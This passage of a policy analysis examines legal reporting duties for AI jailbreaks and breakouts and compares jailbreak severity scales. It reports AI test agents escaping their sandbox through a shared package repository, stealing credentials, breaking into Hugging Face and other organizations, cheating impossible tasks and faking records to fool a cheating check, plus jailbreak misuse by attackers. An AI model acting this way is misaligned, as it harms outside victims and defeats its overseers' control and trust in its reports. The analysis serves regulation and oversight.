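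In the Mexican case, Gambit was testing new ways to track hackers when it found Claude conversations about the breaches in publicly available material. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. If Anthropic had not already noticed the theft, any reporting deadline would have started no earlier than Gambit's warning. Anthropic would also have had to decide how much weight to give the denials from some of the alleged victims.

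Stolen credentials can hide an attacker even from a watchful developer. The activist who targeted European parties worked for a month through stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The activist's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' legitimate owners, so a developer that noticed something wrong might have investigated the owners first.

Harm is hardest to trace when the model only gives advice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with troubleshooting weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. A developer might find such a conversation in its logs but could rarely connect it to a particular bombing.

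Even if it could, the laws would differ on what must be reported. A bombing that killed 60 people would be reportable in the EU if the model's advice had led to it, but probably not in California, because SB 53's clause on weapons assistance doesn't cover conventional explosives.

Developers may also prefer not to investigate attacks too closely. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, legal scholars have warned since 2024 that developers may avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A file that traces a conversation to a named victim would be more useful to a plaintiff than a general risk assessment.

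### What the victims may have to report

The victim is usually better placed to assess the damage and may have its own reporting duty. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization must generally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach. Banks and other financial firms must also report major IT incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, as explained in *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* by the law firm A&O Shearman.

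These duties apply whether or not the attacker used AI, and the victim may not know if they did. A data protection authority could receive a full account of a theft that doesn't mention a model, while the AI Office receives an account of the model's misuse with little about the damage, and somebody would have to link the two.

A warning from the developer can make that connection and also start the victim's own deadline. If Anthropic had told a European company on a Monday morning that GTG-1002 had taken its customers' account details, the company would normally have had until Thursday morning to notify its data protection authority. If the attackers had taken only product designs, that rule would not have applied, because it covers only personal data.

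## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the proposals that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. This was a breakout, meaning that the agents left their test environment and acted on outside systems without authorization. No user had jailbroken them, but the incident was the first public test of the reporting thresholds that also apply to jailbreaks. California concluded that its law did not require a report. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident in the EU.

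### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that its products use to block hacking. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. They found they could leave messages for each other in an internal repository of software packages, and then used previously unknown flaws in that repository to get online. There they collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, they got into Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

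METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

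The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyze more than a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that some of its judgment calls reflected a worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators, a worry that a regulator with the power to demand documents doesn't have.

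### What OpenAI knew, and when

Reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, shows that some of the company's staff had seen related problems well before the break-in.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the package repository; around the same time, an internal team notices some unauthorized internet access |
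| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the repository, and switch it off |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
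| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's announcement came less than 72 hours after the company made the connection. Even New York's law, which sets a 72-hour deadline, would have allowed more time if it had been in force and covered the event.

If the takeover that OpenAI found on July 5 counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code of Practice, and if the Act covered the test at all, a signatory would have had to report it by July 10. The agents first got into Hugging Face's live systems the next day. A report might not have prevented the attack, but writing one would have forced somebody to explain how the agents had taken control. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages to each other mattered.

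### California's response

California said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is clearly right for most of the definition. The agents escaped their developer's control, but loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Nothing public suggests damage near $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the incident meets the part of the definition about deception. The agents researched ways to fake, edit or delete records of their actions, and METR found some successful faking in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. SB 53 has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exception would not obviously apply.

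However, METR saw faking only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool a check for cheating that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built. SB 53 also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the state could reasonably regard this faking as cheating on a test. But the same group of agents also attacked a real company, and a developer that found both in its own logs would be safer reporting them.

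Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have chosen the earlier bill, Pho reports. SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in. It treated a model acting without a user's request as a reportable incident if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a large cyberattack on infrastructure. OpenAI would have found it hard to deny that the risk had increased after calling the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization and "a critical shift in the security landscape".

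California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, making the company a "public nuisance" under state law, and that its safety promises were deceptive. His office began investigating after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

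The complaint accuses OpenAI's models of trying to "deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which closely resembles SB 53's clause on deception. But even if Bonta believed that OpenAI should have filed a report under SB 53, he could seek a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. In the nuisance case, he is asking for a court order to change how OpenAI works and for any profits from the practices he calls risky. The older, broader nuisance law may be more useful to a prosecutor than SB 53, although it leads to a lawsuit four months later rather than an early warning.

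Other states also reacted. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office described the model as one OpenAI had "released", but OpenAI says the main model was an internal prototype. Whether the model was released matters little in California, where the reporting duty does not depend on release, but it could be decisive in the EU.

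Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. They add that the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, which is hard to show when the AI acted by itself.

### The European Commission's response

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on July 31, two days before it gained its enforcement powers. Anthropic was involved because one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

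According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents before the AI Office formally requested information from them. If OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, it did not concede a legal duty to report it.

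Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed in October that the AI Office had sent requests to providers of the most advanced models, but did not name them. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, attributes this to a December 4 Bloomberg report that cited people familiar with the matter. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organizations. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far and was still assessing the replies.

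The AI Office's requests give the Commission a way to act even if the original event was not reportable. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing such a request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own".

### Whether the break-in was a serious incident

The argument against having to report the break-in is that it caused none of the harms the AI Act lists. Fischer and Presta note that it did not lead to death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. On that view, OpenAI told the AI Office more than the Act required.

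The argument in favor relies on the Commission's non-binding guidelines, which add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. An attack on another company's servers is not the most natural example of the breaches the guidelines describe.

But OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI on July 19, when they gained administrator control of a cluster in its cloud systems and set up connections that potentially exposed a limited part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. This attack received less attention than the one on Hugging Face, but it fits the guidelines better because the developer's models breached its own infrastructure.

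The Commission might also be able to rely on the list of harms. One agent gathered 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and shared them with the other agents. If any of those users were in the EU, the episode may have involved personal data. A human thief would have broken data protection law by using the credentials, but an AI agent has no legal obligations. The Commission would therefore have to argue that OpenAI broke the law by letting its agents process the data, or that Hugging Face broke it by failing to protect its systems. Either argument could succeed, but both are harder to make than in a case with a human attacker.

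The argument against a duty to report is stronger on the text of the Act alone, but a developer in the same position would still be safer reporting. For a signatory of the Code, the five-day period would have started on July 20, when OpenAI made the connection, and ended on July 25.

### Whether the research exemption removes the duty

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. Constantin reports that lawyers cite these exclusions to argue that the Act doesn't cover the two companies' tests. The internal prototype that did most of the hacking is an especially clear example of a research model. Without some exemption, the Act would regulate ordinary laboratory experiments even when they affect nobody outside the company.

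But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. If it was already on the EU market when the tests ran, OpenAI cannot easily describe it as a prototype. Agents running on both models also shared information through the same message board, so it would be hard to treat the prototype's attack as a separate event. The Act covers harm that a model indirectly leads to, so even a smaller contribution by GPT-5.6 Sol could be enough.

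The exclusion in Article 2 also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned an isolated test. One could still argue that the phrase applies because the agents operated on a company's live systems. The exclusion's purpose supports this argument better than its wording does, since a test that harms outsiders is no longer a private experiment.

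As a third route, the sources behind the Bloomberg report suggested treating the breakouts as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among them. The Commission also treats all versions a developer makes from one large training run as the same model, even before release.

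That last point could cause OpenAI trouble over the July 19 attack on its own systems. OpenAI says that some of those agents ran on an internal model from the same family as Astra, its next product, but that the two models were distinct because their later training differed. If both came from the same large training run, the Commission could still treat them as one model, which OpenAI put on the market in September.

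The exemption probably protects a prototype that is never released and never breaks out of the laboratory. It is much weaker for a model already on sale, and its effect on an unreleased version of a later product is unsettled. The Commission might prefer to avoid the problem by basing a case on risk assessment for the released models. It could then impose a fine without establishing whether developers must report breakouts during testing.

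### What this means for a jailbreak found in testing

Most jailbreaks found in testing harm nobody, so they are not serious incidents even if the exemption doesn't apply. The dispute matters when a test of a jailbroken model causes harm outside the laboratory.

*Example: a jailbreak test that goes wrong*

*In March 2027, a developer's red team jailbreaks an agent inside a sealed test environment. The agent produces forbidden hacking tools but stays inside. The developer has no serious incident to report. A week later, the same jailbroken agent escapes and deletes records at a European hospital, and a patient dies as a result. If the model is already on the EU market, the developer must report the death, within 10 days if it has signed the Code. If the model is an unreleased prototype, the developer can argue that the exemption removes the duty.*

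Few developers would want to make that last argument publicly after a death, but it shows how much could depend on the model's commercial status, which is unrelated to the harm.

If a developer later releases the model, the exemption may only delay disclosure, because a signatory of the Code must still describe relevant jailbreaks in the Model Report at release. A model that is never released doesn't need a Model Report, so the AI Office may never learn about jailbreaks of the developer's most capable internal systems.

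California has no equivalent exemption. SB 53 applies from the start of training, and large developers must send Cal OES regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If OpenAI's assessments covered the Hugging Face agents, the state may have received a confidential summary, even though the break-in did not require an incident report.

### Slower disclosures

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents within a day of the decisive alert. Disclosure of other breakouts took much longer. Fischer and Presta report that when OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox.

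OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its investigation. The EU's Code addresses this by separating a short initial report from the full analysis, and California lets developers amend what they have filed. If a 72-hour rule had covered such breaches, OpenAI would have taken about ten times as long as allowed.

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after The Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. That delay doesn't show when Google told the three companies, which matters more for limiting the damage.

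The outside laboratory that ran the test in the Gemini case may have been the first to know that something had gone wrong, but the reporting laws largely don't cover testers. The duties in the EU and the three states fall on the developer. The same gap exists for jailbreaks, because an outside red team can know about one for days before it tells the company. A law could address this by requiring developers to include a clause in their contracts that obliges testers to notify them promptly.

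Neither delay clearly broke a reporting law. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met California's definition, which New York and Illinois will also use from January. They note that most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data.

### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and it wants developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

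OpenAI's proposal would have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable because it defines a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, with no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. This definition is more important than extending the law to models in testing, which would not have made the break-in reportable. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident already isn't limited to released models, and the break-in fell outside it mainly because nobody was hurt.

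The word "could" might also cover near misses. If an agent attacked a bank and the bank's defenses stopped it, a regulator could argue that the attack was capable of succeeding. But a very loose reading would cover any test in which a model showed that it could hack, which is what ExploitGym is designed to test. Legislators would need to limit the definition to conduct aimed at real outside systems.

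Most jailbreaks would remain outside the definition. A universal jailbreak that got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent would not qualify, because it would not bypass any third party's security controls. If a red team jailbroke an agent and the agent then attacked a company's live systems, the definition would apply because of the attack, not the jailbreak. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's package repository, which began on June 26, would probably not qualify, because the controls they defeated were OpenAI's.

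OpenAI asked for monitoring, and accounts of its request mention no new deadline for reporting. Monitoring would still be useful, since a developer cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed. But OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the on-call staff let the test continue. A duty to tell someone outside the company would address that failure more directly.

OpenAI may also have commercial reasons for its request. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who said stricter rules could help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The expert's argument is somewhat persuasive, but SB 53 covers only developers that train models above a very high computing threshold, so small companies would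 mostly avoid the cost.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, CalMatters, 2026). He also brought together a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and told agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. One sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors.

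The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. It proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

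The Governor of California's list of the recommendations says only that the state should "expand" incident reporting. It gives no new definition, threshold or deadline, and does not mention near misses or failed safeguards. The list therefore does not establish that a jailbreak that has harmed nobody would become reportable.

In support of the proposals, Newsom's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. An expansion that still required death or injury would miss most of these incidents, so legislators will probably lower the threshold of harm, at least for breakouts. The change may not extend to jailbreaks, because a rule about agents entering outside systems would not cover a chatbot that gives its user dangerous advice.

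Legislators could make serious jailbreaks reportable by restoring SB 1047's clause on the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". They could also define near misses, as the EU's Code does, and require a report when someone misuses a jailbroken model but fails to do serious harm. The clause on controls might apply as soon as a tester shows that a public model's safeguards have failed, while a rule on near misses would normally apply only after someone has tried to misuse the model.

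Independent testing might also bring jailbreaks to the state's attention. Testers who examine a model throughout its development will almost certainly find some, and the state could require them to report the worst. How much the state learns would depend largely on whether testers send their results to it or only to the developer that hired them.

The recommendations are not law, so until a bill passes, a developer that finds a serious jailbreak in testing has no new duty to tell California. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

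## Grading a jailbreak's severity and tying the grade to legal duties

A law that required reports of jailbreaks before they caused harm would need a way to identify the serious ones, and no law in force provides one. Since June 2026, several groups have proposed scales for grading jailbreaks. Legislators could use the grades to decide which jailbreaks developers must report and how quickly.

The most detailed public proposal came out of the dispute over Fable 5. On June 30, Anthropic outlined four criteria that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It complained that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak and said it hoped the work would become a basis for binding rules for the whole industry. A few days later it published a fuller draft for cyber misuse, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

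### How the CJS scale works

A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gains from it, and the other two measure how soon it could become a real problem.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information | 0: no gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
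| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

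Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who is already good at hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the user must be at prompting language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker still needs the expertise to tell which answers work.

The grader adds up the four scores, and the total falls into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

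Because the scores are added, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. A dangerous technique that only one trusted tester knows could get the same total as a much milder one that anybody can copy from a forum. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in only six hours, but the jailbreak would apparently have scored 0 for discoverability while the institute kept it confidential.

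The calculated level is a minimum. A grader may raise it but not lower it, and Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to do so:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- Nobody can fix it soon.
- It becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed jailbreaks.

Neither the four axes nor these examples include active misuse. Anthropic's June outline, however, gave attackers using a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class. The list of reasons is open-ended, so a grader could still raise the level for active misuse, but the draft doesn't require it.

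*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic's main worked example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, it let attackers run almost any code on affected systems, and an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

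Anthropic gives a hypothetical example in which someone jailbreaks a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. In two versions, this happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the flaw. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak gets a severe grade. In a third version, it happens today, when every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing, but the capability gain is zero, so the grade falls to CJS-0.

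Log4Shell itself still has the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws. This doesn't conflict with the CJS grade, because CVSS grades the flaw, which remains very dangerous on unpatched servers, while the CJS grades the help that a jailbroken model gives an attacker.

The same reasoning explains how Anthropic and the US government could disagree sharply about Fable 5. Anthropic's evidence was that weaker models could do the same work, which would make the capability gain zero and the jailbreak CJS-0. If the technique had exposed the abilities of Mythos, as David Sacks feared, the capability gain could have been 4. Using the scale would have shown that a test on harder flaws was missing, but that test would still have been needed.

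### The CNAS and 0DIN schemes

CNAS published its own four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline:

- Universality: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- Depth: whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task in which the model acts as an agent.
- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere.
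- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who reads a published prompt.

Three of these closely resemble axes of the CJS. Depth is the main addition, and it is useful because a jailbreak that lasts through a week of autonomous work is far more useful to an attacker than one that produces a single answer. CNAS also covers every kind of misuse, including biological weapons. But it has no points and no rule for combining the axes, so two officials could agree on all four ratings and still disagree about the overall severity.

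0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, has a formula. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

Each variable runs from 0 to 1:

- BV is the share of the tested vendors whose models the technique affects.
- BM is the share of the tested models that it affects.
- RT, or retargetability, is the share of the tested subjects on which it works.
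- FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the forbidden answers, as a percentage divided by 100.

In 0DIN's example, a technique works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers of 80% quality. The score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95.

Now suppose another technique works on only one of those ten models but gives flawless answers on all three subjects. Its score is 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 6.65. This second jailbreak ranks lower than the first even if the one model it works on is by far the most dangerous. The formula has no term for a model's abilities, or for what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak.

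It also gives all subjects equal weight. 0DIN's five standard tests cover nerve agents, anthrax, two illegal drugs and the opening chapter of a Harry Potter book, which the model must reproduce word for word. A technique that works for the novel and one drug gets the same retargetability score as one that works for both weapons. This is reasonable for a bounty program that ranks techniques, but a law on catastrophic risk could not use the formula unchanged.

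| What is graded | CJS | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Range of tasks or subjects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How easily others can get or use the technique | Yes | Yes | No |
| Length of the task | No separate axis | Yes | No |
| Number of models affected | No | No | Yes |
| Formula for an overall grade | Yes | No | Yes |

### Later proposals

The CJS may already have a successor. In November 2026, Ferreira reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a system that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The companies named in Anthropic's June outline all belong to the Forum, so the new system probably draws on the July draft.

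OWASP, a software security nonprofit, is developing a broader scale called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the system had reached version 0.8 by the summer and also covers problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents.

MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks, grades whole systems, not individual jailbreaks. It measures how often a system gives acceptable answers normally and under known attacks, and calls the difference the "resilience gap". A system that answered acceptably 95% of the time normally and 70% under attack would have a gap of 25 percentage points. The gap could help a regulator compare products, but a developer couldn't use it to decide whether to report a particular jailbreak.

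### Three ways to use a grade in law

A law could use a jailbreak's severity grade as the threshold for requiring a report. The following rule is an illustration, and none of these groups has proposed it.

*Illustration 1: the grade as a threshold*

*A developer must report a jailbreak of a publicly available model within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that it is CJS-3 or higher, whether or not anyone has misused it. Variants that a single fix would block count as one jailbreak.*

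This rule would greatly reduce the number of reports. Of the hundreds of jailbreaks that FAR.AI found, any that gave attackers nothing beyond what other tools already offered would be graded CJS-0. The rule's last sentence would also prevent separate reports for near-identical variants. The weakness is that reporting depends on a single cut-off. A developer that graded a jailbreak CJS-2 would not report it to the state, and the state would have no particular reason to check the grade.

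A jailbreak's severity grade could instead set the deadline for reporting it. The EU's Code of Practice bases its deadlines on the type of harm that has occurred, which doesn't help when a jailbreak has caused no harm.

*Illustration 2: the grade as a deadline*

*A developer must grade a jailbreak within three days of receiving credible evidence of it. It must then report a CJS-4 jailbreak within 24 hours and a CJS-3 jailbreak within five days, and list CJS-2 jailbreaks in a quarterly summary. If the level rises, the shorter deadline runs from the new grade. A jailbreak that the developer hasn't graded in time counts as CJS-4.*

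Suppose a researcher sends a developer convincing evidence on March 1, and the developer grades the jailbreak CJS-3 on March 3. The report is due March 8. On March 10, someone posts the technique online, and the developer raises the grade to CJS-4 the same day. The developer must send an updated report by March 11.

Under this rule, a grade that is one level too low usually delays a report without preventing it. The regulator can also check the quarterly summary for grades that seem too low. But the summaries add paperwork, and a regulator with a small staff might not read them.

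The third possibility is to treat the grade as evidence that a developer's case for its model's safety no longer holds.

*Illustration 3: the grade as evidence*

*A confirmed jailbreak of CJS-3 or higher is presumed to undermine the developer's justification for accepting the model's risks. The developer must update the justification and send it to the regulator, unless it shows that the justification already allowed for a jailbreak of that level and that the remaining safeguards still work.*

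This fits the EU's system best, because signatories of the Code must already update their Model Reports when something has materially undermined them. At present the developer decides what is material. If serious jailbreaks were presumed to be material, the developer would have to explain why a particular one was not.

A developer could also adopt this rule without waiting for a legislature by writing it into its Model Report or California framework. Few developers are likely to do so while their competitors stay vague.

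The third design is the safest to start with. Under it, a wrong grade leads at worst to an unnecessary reassessment or an argument about whether one was necessary, while under the first design a wrong grade can completely hide a dangerous jailbreak. But the third design is also the slowest unless the law adds a short initial notice, because an update under the Code can take more than a month.

### Developers grading their own models

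All three rules would give developers a reason to choose low grades. The CJS partly protects against this because nobody may lower the calculated level, but a developer can get the same result by giving low scores on the axes. For example, the developer could accept that a jailbreak works on many tasks and still score the capability gain as zero after comparing it with a generous selection of other tools.

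The obvious solution is to have outsiders do the grading. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a process in which officials would grade each reported jailbreak and choose a response to match. Responses would range from a simple patch, through limiting access to users with verified identities, to taking the model offline. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would similarly have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and place independent examiners inside the companies. Its levels apply to models, but the examiners could also check how a company grades its jailbreaks.

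Government graders would need working copies of the jailbreaks, early access to the models and enough staff to keep up. They could reasonably check every grade of CJS-3 or above and a random sample of the lower grades. The sample matters more because understated grades will be among the lower ones.

Governments aren't neutral either. In grading the Fable 5 jailbreak, the government would also have been judging its own order. Grades would be more credible if an independent body assigned them, and also if they could be appealed. Both the developer and the finder of a jailbreak should be able to appeal, since the finder is more likely to think the grade is too low. An appeal should not suspend the duty to report, because a developer could then delay every report by appealing.

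Resilient Cyber raises a related concern about who owns the scale. If AI companies maintain it, they face the same doubts as software vendors that score flaws in their own products. The newsletter favors a body such as OWASP, although its author is a founding member of OWASP's scoring project.

Who owns the scale matters more once a law refers to it. If a statute required reports of "CJS-3 jailbreaks" and Anthropic later moved the boundary between CJS-2 and CJS-3, a private company would in effect have changed the law. Legislators could avoid this by naming a fixed version or by letting an agency approve each new one. New York's office might be able to use its rulemaking power to adopt a scale, at least for additional information about incidents.

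### Disagreement between graders

Honest graders will also disagree about what counts as output that "significantly accelerates" experts, which the top score for capability gain requires. They can even disagree about breadth, which seems simpler to judge. FAR.AI and Anthropic, for example, use different tests for a universal jailbreak. Near the boundary between two levels, a one-point difference on one axis could decide whether a report is due, although nobody would think it made the jailbreak several times more serious.

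A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing many worked examples and requiring a short written reason for each score. It could also set a rule for close cases, such as using the higher of two defensible grades until someone resolves the disagreement. That rule would produce some unnecessary reports, but this seems acceptable if each report is a confidential notice of a page or two.

Disagreement about the facts is harder to deal with than disagreement about the scores. A grader who has tried a technique on three easy targets doesn't know how broadly it works. The model's developer can usually test further, but it has little incentive to discover that the jailbreak is worse than it looked. A rule could require the developer to test a jailbreak on a standard set of difficult tasks before giving it a low grade.

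### Grades that change over time

A jailbreak's grade depends on what attackers could do without it, so the grade falls as other tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in setting thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities, because what counts as advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. With new models arriving every few weeks, a CJS-3 jailbreak could become CJS-1 within months even if no one fixes it.

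This is sensible for setting priorities, because a developer shouldn't assign its best engineers to an ability that everyone has. But if a legal duty depends on the grade, developers have a reason to delay grading, since a developer that waited long enough might have nothing left to report. The law could prevent this by basing the duty to report on the grade at the date when the developer received credible evidence. A later fall in the grade could end the duty to send updates, but not excuse a missing report.

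A jailbreak's grade can also rise, mainly because the technique becomes easier to discover. A secret technique scores 0 for discoverability and gets the maximum score once somebody posts it. Early warning is most useful while the technique is still secret, which is also when its grade is lowest. A law could deal with this by using discoverability only to set the reporting deadline, not to determine whether a report is due.

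Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools it uses as a baseline. If the baseline includes what those models can do once jailbroken, the least protected model on the market lowers the severity grade for jailbreaks of every other developer's models. Grok 4.5 is so easy to jailbreak that a competitor could argue that attackers can already do anything a jailbroken Grok can. The competitor may be right that a jailbreak of its own model therefore adds little risk, but a reporting rule based on that argument would demand less from every developer whenever one of them was careless. A better baseline for a reporting duty would be what other models can do with their safeguards working.

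California's SB 53 goes further in that direction, because its exclusion for public information doesn't cover information available only from other foundation models. A jailbreak could therefore be graded CJS-0 while its output still counted toward a catastrophic risk under state law. Any law that combined the two standards would have to choose one baseline.

### Harms outside cybersecurity

The CJS covers only cyber misuse, so it fits the American state laws poorly. A California rule based on the CJS would leave out jailbreaks that help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, which matter most to SB 53, and would grade only those that matter least. The scale fits the EU's rules better because the Code treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable.

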